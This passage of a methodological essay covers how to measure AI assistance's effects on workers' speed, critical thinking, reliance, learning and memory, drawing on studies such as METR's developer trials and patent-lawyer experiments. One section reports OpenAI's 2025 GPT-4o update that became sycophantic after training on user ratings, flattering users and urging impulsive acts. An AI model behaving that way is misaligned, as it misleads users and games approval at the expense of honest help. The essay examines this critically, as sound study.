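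In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. For the ten who had been in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Logging time had also become harder, because people often did something else while they waited for an AI agent to finish. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

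Users' forecasts may still help identify the tasks that suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all tasks and a 12% speedup on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers could be right, since someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of several days, but the dashboard might be of little value.

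The survey asked about value in several ways to check whether people's answers agreed. The answers correlated moderately, and METR discarded only 10 of 359 responses for poor quality. But this agreement is evidence only of reliability, since someone who always doubled the true figure would also give consistent answers. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

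Estimates based on logs can also overstate the benefit. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate that seven of its staff finished AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. It calls this a soft upper bound, because a tenfold time saving on the tasks people give to AI doesn't mean they produce ten times as much value.

### What people mean by critical thinking

People's reports of their own thinking are harder to check than their reports of time, which can be compared with a clock. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 real examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, and whether AI had changed the effort needed for six mental activities, such as analysing a problem or evaluating an answer. They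 reported critical thinking in 555 examples (59%), and generally said that AI reduced the effort.

People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were confident in their own ability. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) add that people who were confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's output reported more critical thinking, while general trust in AI made no significant difference. However, all of these measures came from the same questionnaire, so people who like to think of themselves as competent may report both high confidence and plenty of critical thinking.

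Participants also meant different things by the term. Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving examples at the start, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email. Even so, 125 participants described checking replies against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, 114 described comparing them with outside sources, and 30 described writing or revising prompts. Someone who reworded a prompt and someone who spent an hour checking legal sources could both answer "yes". An officer who checks every figure out of habit might answer "no" because the checking feels routine.

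The questions about effort were ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort in using AI with less effort in thinking critically, often when they were happy with the AI's reply. "Less effort" could therefore mean that the AI had saved some typing, which an employer would welcome, or that the person had stopped evaluating what the AI wrote, which would worry an employer.

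The survey is good evidence of what workers notice about their own thinking, but much weaker evidence that AI made them think less critically. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation, and they suggest that future studies use think-aloud sessions or task-based tests.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) calls this kind of critical thinking "underdefined" and proposes a questionnaire to measure it. A good questionnaire can make people's answers easier to compare, but developing one takes more work than writing a list of questions.

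### Building and testing a scale

A scale is a set of statements that users rate, and a researcher combines their ratings into a score. If a user misreads one statement, the others limit the effect on the score. The Generative AI Reliance Types Scale, which Hossain and Nawmi published in 2026, shows how researchers build and test a scale.

The team started with four ways of relying on AI in academic writing, drawn from theory. They split one of these, strategic reliance, into planning how to use the AI and evaluating what it produces, which gave them five subscales. They wrote 25 statements. Three academics reviewed them, and the team dropped three that repeated others and two that didn't fit well, leaving four for each subscale. Then 382 undergraduates at a US university rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

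| Subscale | Example of what students rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | Setting objectives for the AI before each session | 3.54 |
| Critical evaluation | Checking facts against authoritative sources | 5.11 |
| Instrumental | Having the AI rephrase complex sentences | 3.92 |
| Dependent | Accepting the AI's output by default | 2.64 |
| Dialogic | Brainstorming with the AI | 4.29 |

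Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the statements group together as the theory predicts. The researcher specifies the groups (the factors), and a program calculates how well they reproduce the correlations between students' answers. One common measure of fit, CFI, should be at least 0.90, and another, RMSEA, no more than 0.08. With strategic reliance as a single factor, the scale failed on both (0.795 and 0.122). With planning and evaluation as separate factors, it narrowly passed (0.916 and 0.079). Students who checked the AI's output didn't necessarily plan how to use it.

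The analysis also found one weak statement. The square of a statement's loading is the share of the variation in its answers that its factor explains. Nineteen statements had loadings of at least 0.66, so their factors explained at least 44% of the variation in each. The other statement, about avoiding AI unless it suits one's objectives, had a loading of 0.25, so its factor explained about 6%. Hossain and Nawmi recommend rewording or replacing it. They also recommend a five-point scale, because students hardly distinguished "slightly disagree" from the options next to it.

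The subscales' reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, which here means that the statements within each subscale gave consistent results. The same structure fitted men and women, students whose parents had and hadn't been to university, and science and non-science students, so a difference between these groups' averages is less likely to come from their reading the statements differently. Nobody has yet tested whether students give similar answers a few weeks later.

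These results show which answers go together, but not whether students do what they say they do. To check that, Hossain and Nawmi compared the scores with other measures and found, for example, that strategic reliance correlated at 0.61 with AI literacy. But those measures were also self-reports. The questions about writing outcomes asked what students used AI to achieve, and nobody marked their writing.

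Interviews with 14 of the students gave the survey some support, since their descriptions of how they used AI broadly matched its statements. Seven of them described depending heavily on AI, but all seven said they had since stopped. They may have changed, or they may have been embarrassed to admit that they hadn't. If they were embarrassed, the survey's low average for dependent reliance is probably an underestimate.

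Students can't know whether a few of the statements are true of them. One is about identifying biases in the AI's text, and a student who misses most of them can honestly agree with it. In the prototype study described earlier, none of the 11 people whose models had label leakage noticed the mistake, and some might well have called themselves careful checkers.

A researcher could test the critical evaluation subscale by planting errors in a draft and seeing whether high scorers catch more of them. Hossain and Nawmi suggest comparing the scores with logs of students' conversations, and call this comparison the strongest available test. Anyone who wanted to use the scale with policy officers would have to rewrite the statements about academic work and test the structure again.

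### Measuring workload with the NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a much older questionnaire about how demanding a task was. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare these six factors two at a time, choosing the one that contributed more to their workload, and those choices determine how much each rating counts toward the overall score. Many researchers skip that step and simply average the six ratings.

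Five of the ratings describe how the work felt, so the officer is the right person to ask. The sixth, performance, is the officer's opinion of how well the task went. It runs from perfect (0) to failure (100), so a fluent but inaccurate draft could lower the average by making the officer think the task went well. For example, if an officer's six ratings average 40 and the chatbot's confident prose changes the performance rating from 40 to 10, the average falls to 35, although the work was just as demanding. Reporting the six ratings separately avoids this.

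A lower workload can also be a bad sign. Welzel and Vincent, who gave their participants a TLX questionnaire, cite a study in which users preferred a more automated assistant because it was easier, even though it had less cognitive benefit.

### When the answer is the outcome

In the car-feature experiment, people felt less ownership of ideas that an AI had rewritten. That feeling wouldn't be mistaken even if a log showed that they had written most of the words themselves. If a company cares whether its staff feel that their work is their own, their answers measure that directly.

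Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, similarly score maths and coding by whether the result is right, but ask users about conversations meant to provide emotional support. For these conversations, 100 people each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work. Over three rounds, they ranked replies from different versions of a model without knowing which was which. Some versions used techniques meant to help the model infer what people think and feel. These versions often scored higher on benchmarks, but the gains were often too small for users to notice.

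Users asked about their own work may be polite to the researcher or misunderstand the question. An officer who uses the best chatbots every day may also give 5 out of 10 to a chatbot that a beginner would give 9. Random assignment balances these differences between groups on average, but it doesn't make one officer's 5 comparable with another's 9.

A satisfaction rating is conclusive only about whether the user was satisfied. If a researcher uses it to claim that the chatbot gave good advice, it needs an outside check, like any other evidence.

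### When ratings become a target

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A ChatGPT update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of scores. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't determine how much of the effect came from the ratings alone, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

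The tests before the launch didn't reveal the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

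The trial with users was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the trial.

Suppose a rating is the sum of a reply's usefulness and how much it flatters the user. A reply that points out a flaw in the officer's plan might get 7 for usefulness and 0 for flattery, while one that praises the plan might get 5 and 3. The second reply has the higher total, so training on the ratings makes replies like it more common. Ratings may track usefulness quite well as long as no reply contains much flattery, but training on them can change that, so evidence that they were valid for an old model may not apply to a new one.

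OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following bad advice, but not when they never find out it was bad. OpenAI's later promises to test for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a launch are better protection, because neither relies on users noticing the problem.

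A council could make a similar mistake without training a model. If it tried five chatbots and bought the one its officers rated highest, it might be choosing the one that criticised their drafts least.

### Asking better questions

Specific questions are easier to answer accurately than general ones. If officers are asked "Did you think critically about the chatbot's answers?", each has to decide what counts as thinking critically. If they are asked "Which figures did you check, and where?", the researcher can compare their answers with the log. METR similarly recommends defining carefully what a survey is meant to estimate. It also suggests asking managers about the value of their employees' work, since managers may give less biased answers.

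It also helps to ask people only about what they experienced. The researcher can randomly give half the officers a chatbot, have everyone log their time, and compare the two groups' averages. No officer then has to guess how long the work would have taken had they been in the other group.

The logs may still contain errors that differ between the groups, but the correction used for LLM judges works here too. Suppose officers with a chatbot report an average of 150 minutes and officers without one report 200. Screen recordings of a random sample from each group show that the first group under-reports by 30 minutes on average and the second by 5. The corrected averages are 180 and 205, so the chatbot saved 25 minutes rather than the 50 minutes calculated from the logs.

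Users have less to remember if they are asked about their work during the task. Lee and colleagues suggest experience sampling, in which a program asks people a short question at intervals while they work. An officer could rate their frustration every twenty minutes. But some questions change the behavior they are meant to measure. An officer who has just read "Have you checked this claim?" will probably check it. To measure this effect, the researcher can give the questions to a random half of the officers and compare the finished briefs.

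Finally, a record of officers' goals written before the session guards against faulty memory. An officer who set out to compare three options but ended up with a polished case for one may remember wanting that all along. The researcher can show them the original list and ask why they dropped a goal. If they dropped the comparison because two of the options turned out to be illegal, the change was sensible. If they can't give a reason, the researcher may be able to tell from the log whether the chatbot had stopped mentioning the other two options.

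## Measuring what remains after the task

To find out whether an officer can still write a good brief when the chatbot is down, researchers have to test the officer again later. They call an effect "transfer" when it carries over to a later task after the original support is gone.

Delayed measures capture different constructs, and they need different intervals:

| Measure | Construct | When to take it |
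|---|---|---|
| A new brief written without the chatbot | Skill | A day later at the earliest, and months later for learning on the job |
| Questions about the evidence in the brief | Knowledge | About a week later |
| Asking who came up with each idea or passage | Source memory | A week or more later, when the officer might have to declare AI use |
| Whether the officer got what they wanted | Goal attainment | When the goal falls due |
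| The same tests repeated during months of use | Dependence and gradual change | At several points over the period |

### Less effort, better letters

In *Coach not crutch* (2025, revised February 2026), Lira, Rogers and colleagues tested whether practising with AI makes people better or worse at writing cover letters alone. In one experiment, 2,238 online participants rewrote a poor letter and then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as being brief and making it easy to reply. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise on another letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, to practise without the tool, or to skip practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, and 87% returned the next day to rewrite another.

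People who practised with the tool did so for 3.7 minutes, against 4.2 for those who practised alone, and pressed about a quarter as many keys. Yet the letters they wrote without it scored 0.38 standard deviations higher that day and 0.41 higher the next. They didn't report learning more than the others, so a questionnaire would not have shown the gain.

A further experiment, with 2,003 people, suggests that the tool helped mostly by showing people a good example. Some participants could only look at a letter that the AI had rewritten, not edit it. They spent about three minutes less than people who practised alone, but their later letters scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, about the same as the letters of people who had used the tool.

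These results look stronger than they are because people who used the AI tool were compared with people who practised alone, which taught them almost nothing. A day later, those who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised at all (the difference was 0.05 standard deviations, well within chance).

Lira and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,997 people, in which some practised with AI and others got feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. The AI group's letters later scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editor group's. But when other readers saw pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, the two groups did equally well. The scores measured how closely each letter followed the five principles the AI tool was designed to follow, so its users may have learned the scoring system better than they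 learned to write a persuasive letter.

GPT-4o gave those scores. On a sample of 100 letters, its scores correlated with the average of two people's ratings at 0.70, about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.74). Scoring with Claude gave similar results. The gain over practising alone also appeared in readers' choices, so it is unlikely to be only a bias in the AI scoring. But the study tested one kind of letter, a day after a few minutes of practice. It doesn't show that an officer who reads a chatbot's briefs will get better at deciding what a council should do.

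### When unaided work gets worse

Other studies found the opposite. *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students with GPT-4 did much better on practice problems but scored 17% worse than the others once they lost access. Many had apparently copied the answers. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

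Lira and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the fact that a finished letter shows the principles behind it, whereas the answer to a maths problem often doesn't show the method. A policy brief is somewhere in between, because an officer can learn how to lay out costs by reading a good one but can't see which options the writer considered and rejected.

How people use the AI may matter as much as the task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let some students, chosen at random, use AI. A week later, everyone took a test and wrote another essay on the topic without help.

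| | Advantage of students allowed AI |
|---|---|
| Knowledge test, same day, unaided | 0.28 SD |
| Essay, same day, AI allowed | 0.34 SD |
| Knowledge test, a week later, unaided | 0.21 SD |
| Essay, a week later, unaided | 0.24 SD |

The same-day essay reflected both what students had learned and what the AI wrote for them. The later essay separated the two, and most of the advantage remained.

It disappeared among students who had the AI do the writing. But only about 70% of those allowed to use AI did so, and Contractor and Reyes classified 9% of these users as having it write for them. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly seven students, and they chose to work this way. The result is consistent with the Turkish trial but adds little to it.

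Contractor and Reyes also kept the time for learning equal, which isolates how much students learn per minute. Outside a laboratory, a student who has a finished essay after ten minutes may stop. AI could then raise learning per minute while reducing total learning.

The same paper summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later unaided test. By contrast, the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that law students who used AI early in a piece of legal analysis did better later, after they lost access to it.

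Readers can find more such experiments in *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), which links to them in a table. Deming read more than 75 studies of AI in education and classifies 49 of 75 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null, and 10 as negative. The review is more useful for finding papers than for judging AI's overall effect, because a count gives a one-hour laboratory study the same weight as a term-long classroom study.

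To check whether researchers had hidden unfavourable results, Deming looked at 14 studies that had registered their plans in advance. Nine of them (64%) were positive, almost the same share as in the whole set. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 87%. The table would also still be missing any registered study whose results were never published.

### Patent lawyers after three months

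In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. A random two-thirds got an AI drafting tool for their everyday work. After about 10 days and again after about 90, all the lawyers drafted a patent for a simulated invention, and those with the tool could use it. The second time, everyone also corrected a faulty draft without AI. Attorneys at another firm graded the work without knowing who had the tool.

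Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that lawyers' drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher with AI at 10 days and 0.38 higher at 90 days. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that, when working without AI, senior lawyers who had previously used it showed better judgement than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them scored high and more scored low. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

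The trial is too small to support that conclusion firmly. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper, puts the seniors' gain at 0.45 standard deviations. It adds that only 24 juniors, those with less than seven years' experience, did the unaided task, and that just seven of them had worked without AI. If scores varied equally in both groups, the standard error of the juniors' comparison is roughly

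√(1/7 + 1/17) = 0.45

A real gain as large as the seniors' could therefore easily have gone unnoticed. Seven people are also too few to show how widely juniors' scores normally vary.

An earlier unaided score for each lawyer would have helped. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), specified that up to 350 participants would correct sample drafts in both rounds, but Park lists this task only at 90 days. Park also notes that an AI wrote the faulty draft. Lawyers who had spent three months checking AI text had therefore practised something close to the test, which might explain part of the seniors' gain.

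Lichtenberg reports that Google ran and paid for the trial and employed six of the seven authors. That is a reason to want an independent repeat, although the finding that juniors learned nothing extra does little to promote the company.

### Remembering whose idea it was

Months after a brief is written, a council might ask its officers which parts came from a chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can answer that kind of question. They asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants had a chatbot for both steps, one step or neither. A week later, they saw 40 of their sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. They said which sentences they had worked on, and whether each idea and each sentence had come from them or the chatbot.

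People were worst at remembering the source when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. Compared with when they had thought of and explained an idea alone, their odds of naming the right source were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with only the idea and 86% lower when it had helped with only the sentence.

Readers who mistake a percentage drop in odds for a drop in the percentage of people will overestimate the change. Suppose people correctly attribute 95% of the ideas they produced and explained alone, which gives odds of 95 to 5, or 19. Lowering those odds by 95% gives 0.95, or 49% correct, and lowering them by 86% gives 2.66, or 73% correct. A different starting accuracy would give different percentages.

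Guessing can also produce what looks like a memory gap. Someone who has forgotten everything and always answers "mine" will be right about all their own ideas and wrong about all the AI's. Zindulka and colleagues therefore checked their results with a mathematical model of source memory, which researchers use to separate remembering from guessing.

Participants overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. A researcher who wants to know what a chatbot contributed should therefore check the log rather than ask participants a week later. But source memory is a poor measure of understanding. Whether an officer remembers who suggested the six-month pilot doesn't show whether they can explain why it should last six months.

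Testing recall of the content comes closer to measuring understanding, but the questions have to go beyond wording. Lira and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who wrote essays with AI were less likely to be able to repeat a sentence from them immediately afterwards. Each group had only 18 students, and people rarely need to recite their own essays. A council would learn more by asking what evidence would change the recommendation.

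### Judging reliance by results

Better work doesn't always get people what they want. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) describes an experiment by economists at Tilburg University in which some job-seekers had access to ChatGPT and recruiters from large Dutch companies assessed the cover letters. The letters improved, but IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026) reports that the chance of an interview barely rose. ChatGPT mostly improved the standard passages, while recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation.

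Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining reliance by such results. Reliance is appropriate if the user relied on the AI and achieved the desired outcome, and it is over-reliance if they relied on it and didn't. Under-reliance means the user didn't rely on the AI and failed, when they could have succeeded only by relying on it.

The proposal needs no answer key, and it works for officers with different goals, such as finishing a passable draft by five o'clock or getting ready for a committee.

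Whether reliance is labelled appropriate or excessive depends partly on luck. By this definition, an officer who checks the chatbot's evidence and recommends a sensible pilot has over-relied if a hiring freeze ruins the pilot. Another officer who pastes in an invented figure has relied appropriately if nobody notices and the pilot succeeds. The label can also change over time. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring factual tasks immediately and advice days or weeks later, but a brief that persuades the committee in March may lead to a failed pilot the following year.

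The definitions also treat the two kinds of mistake differently. Here are the labels for an officer who would succeed or fail with and without the chatbot:

| With the chatbot | Without it | Label if the officer relies | Label if the officer doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Appropriate | None |
| Succeeds | Fails | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Fails | Succeeds | Over-reliance | None |
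| Fails | Fails | Over-reliance | None |

An officer with an impossible assignment counts as over-relying just for using the chatbot, even though the officer would also have failed alone. Under-reliance depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it would be more consistent to count over-reliance only when the officer would have succeeded without the chatbot.

Nobody can observe how the same officer would do on the same brief both with and without the chatbot, but an experiment can estimate the average success rate under each condition. Suppose 60% of officers succeed when they must rely on the chatbot and 45% succeed when they must work without it. The chatbot raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the share of officers who need it to succeed could be anything from 15%, if it never causes a failure, to 55%, if it also causes failure for 40% who would have succeeded alone.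 The experiment can show which policy works better on average, but not which officers need the chatbot.

Researchers can reduce the role of luck by averaging over many officers and having experts judge each decision on what the officer could have known at the time. The results are still worth collecting, because without them researchers could keep giving high ratings to well-written letters that get nobody an interview.

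### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Suppose that after each session with the chatbot, an officer checks 2% fewer of its claims than before. After ten sessions, the officer checks 82% as many as at the start, and after 100 sessions only 13%. An experiment that lasts one afternoon has almost no chance of detecting a 2% change, and a change that small would look harmless even if it were detected.

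Grading more conversations might not reveal the problem, because each one may be fine on its own. A chatbot might be mildly encouraging about fifty drafts in a row, until the officer stops showing them to a colleague. The officer then loses a second opinion, and none of the fifty transcripts show that loss. Other effects, such as emotional attachment or a habit of asking the chatbot before making any decision, depend on a relationship that takes time to form. The chatbot may also adapt to what it has learned about the officer.

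Ibrahim and colleagues therefore distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using the AI in place of one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other. An officer who usually thinks independently could accept one false statistic from a chatbot, while another could defer to the chatbot on every decision and happen to get correct answers.

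To measure a gradual change, a researcher has to follow people over time. Half of a group of officers could get the chatbot now and half in six months. Every month, all of them would write a short brief alone, and the researcher would count how often they consulted colleagues. Officers with access would also check a chatbot draft with planted errors. The researcher would need to report results for newcomers and experienced officers separately, because an average could hide harm to one group.

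Existing chat logs cover far more people, but heavy users may differ from light users in ways unrelated to the chatbot. A program that imitates users can show how a chatbot behaves over hundreds of turns, but not whether a person loses a skill, unless researchers have already linked that behaviour to effects on people.

Benefits can also build up or fade with repeated use. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that their participants used the AI only once, so nobody knows whether they would still learn from a tenth example or would have stopped reading the examples by then.

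### People who leave and models that change

Participants drop out of long studies, and if the weaker ones leave, the higher average among those who remain can look like learning. Suppose 40 officers who had worked with a chatbot would average 6 out of 10 on an unaided test, but the ten weakest, who would average 4, don't turn up. The remaining 30 average 6.7, although nobody has improved.

Unaided tests are especially vulnerable to selection bias, because the people who depend most on AI may be the least willing to work without it. Some of METR's developers refused to take part for this reason. Deming describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam, even though the rules supposedly banned AI. After the professor announced a supervised final, many students dropped the course, and the rest averaged 49%. The exams were different, so the gap doesn't measure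 what AI contributed, but it might have been larger if the students who left had stayed.

Researchers should report dropout separately for each group. In the cover-letter experiment with 2,238 people, it was 13% to 14% in every group. In the patent trial, 29 of 43 lawyers without AI (67%) and 62 of 90 with it (69%) did the unaided task, according to Park's figures. Similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. Comparing the pre-study scores of people who left and people who stayed would help to check this. Paying people mainly for the final session would also help.

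The AI may also change before the study ends. Google updated the patent lawyers' tool several times, including switching its main chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 90-day result reflects several versions. A researcher can keep one version throughout or allow updates and record which version each person used. Keeping one version makes the result easier to interpret, but it goes out of date sooner. Results about how people work may last longer. For example, if pupils learn little from copying answers, a more accurate chatbot won't necessarily change that.

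### Unaided skill when the tool will still be there

One reason to test officers without a chatbot is that language models still make mistakes, and people who hand over their reasoning and judgement may lose the abilities they need to notice them. An employer could object that such a test is like testing accountants without a spreadsheet. Ibrahim and colleagues partly agree, saying that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow.

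Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that better AI makes measuring over-reliance more important, since the remaining errors become more convincing. But total harm need not rise. If a chatbot makes 10 errors in a brief and the officer catches half, five remain. If a better one makes two and the officer catches only 10%, an average of 1.8 remain. The second brief is more accurate even though the officer has become far worse at checking, but it could do more damage if its remaining errors are more serious.

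The right test depends on the officer's job. An officer who answers a committee's questions in person needs to understand the policy without a chatbot, so an unaided test measures part of that job. Officers who only write briefs should take the later test with the chatbot available, and again with a version set up to make errors. Junior officers need the unaided test even if they never face a committee, because the council will eventually expect some of them to supervise other people's briefs.

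## Choosing a comparison, with one experiment followed from start to finish

Suppose the briefs that officers write with a chatbot score 7.0 out of 10 on average. A council can't tell from that figure whether the chatbot is worth using, because it also needs to know what the alternative would have scored. There are several alternatives, and they lead to different verdicts:

| Alternative | Average score | Officers with the chatbot are | What the comparison tests |
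|---|---|---|---|
| Officers working alone | 5.5 | 1.5 better | Whether the chatbot helps officers |
| The chatbot working alone | 7.6 | 0.6 worse | Whether officers help the chatbot |
| Two officers without a chatbot | 6.3 | 0.7 better | Whether a chatbot is as good as a colleague |
| Officers using the same chatbot through another interface | 7.3 | 0.3 worse | Whether there is a better way to use it |

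All four results can be true at once. A study that compared only officers with and without the chatbot would show that AI raised quality by 1.5 points. A study that left out officers working alone might suggest that people make the AI's work worse.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "augmentation" when people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" when they also do better than AI alone. Synergy is also Schemmer and colleagues' condition for appropriate reliance. The officers in the table show augmentation but not synergy.

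A lack of synergy doesn't prove that the council should let the chatbot write alone. Suppose one chatbot draft in fifty recommends something illegal and deserves 0. That lowers the chatbot's average by only about 0.15, but the council might prefer slightly worse briefs from officers who would catch the mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest including the expected harm from such errors in the score.

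Researchers also have to decide what "the AI alone" means, since somebody has to write the prompt. The simplest version is to paste in the assignment and keep the first reply. A stronger version might use a prompt that a researcher has refined on other assignments, or have the model write five drafts and pick one. Either way, the chatbot needs the same documents and web access as the officers. The researcher should also generate many briefs, because a single reply could be unusually good or bad.

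### When studies include the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI.

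In one set of experiments in the collection, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone on one task but not on another. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, the AI alone also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

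Most of the evidence came from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. On these, people with AI did 0.27 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On creation tasks, where people produce open-ended content, they did 0.19 better. Combining people and AI worked better for creation than for decisions, but the 95% confidence interval for creation ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the analysis didn't establish synergy there. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and most of the AI systems were not generative.

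Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. They again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, but that estimate uses only 171 of the results. We can't tell from the other 91% whether the AI would have done better without the person.

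The new analysis found more synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the work. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so dividing the work this way is worth testing but not proven to help. The AI agents could also have misread some papers. An agent built on another company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but 30 is a small sample.

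Comparing a combination with "the better of the two" also puts the combination at a slight disadvantage. Suppose people alone, AI alone and people with AI would all average 7.0 in an endlessly large study, but each average in the actual study has a standard error of 0.2. The higher of the first two will then be about 7.11 on average, so the combination will look 0.11 worse than its baseline even though all three are equally good. This bias disappears when one of the two is clearly better, and it is probably too small to explain most of the 0.35. Researchers can avoid it by using a pilot to choose the baseline.

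### A colleague instead of a chatbot

A council could also pair the officer with another officer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of help on 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a day in 2024 developing a product idea for their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know which condition each proposal came from rated it from 1 to 10.

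These are the average scores, in standard deviations above people who worked alone without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Because the design crosses the two kinds of help, it can test whether their benefits are additive. If they were, pairs with AI would have scored about 0.61. They scored 0.22 lower, which suggests that a colleague and a chatbot provide some of the same help, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

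Dell'Acqua and colleagues emphasise that one person with AI did as well as two people without it. The result fits that claim, but a pair can also be compared with two people working separately, who would produce two proposals instead of one. If scores follow a normal curve, the better of two proposals averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, which is more than the pairs' 0.24. The company would have to recognise the better one, though, and participants weren't very good at this. When choosing among five of their own ideas, they picked the best about half the time in pairs without AI and about 37% of the time with AI.

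The study's most striking figure also depends on the comparison. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe as roughly three times the rate for people working alone without AI (5.8%). The rate for pairs without AI was about 9.5%, and its difference from the rate for pairs with AI was not statistically significant. For a company whose employees already work in pairs, the comparison between pairs is more relevant.

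People with AI also had an hour's training in how to prompt it, so the experiment tested the chatbot and the training together. Their proposals were more than twice as long as those written without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that length didn't sway the experts, because among the proposals written without AI, longer ones scored no higher. But those proposals averaged 381 words, so they are weak evidence of how the experts would react to 900 words.

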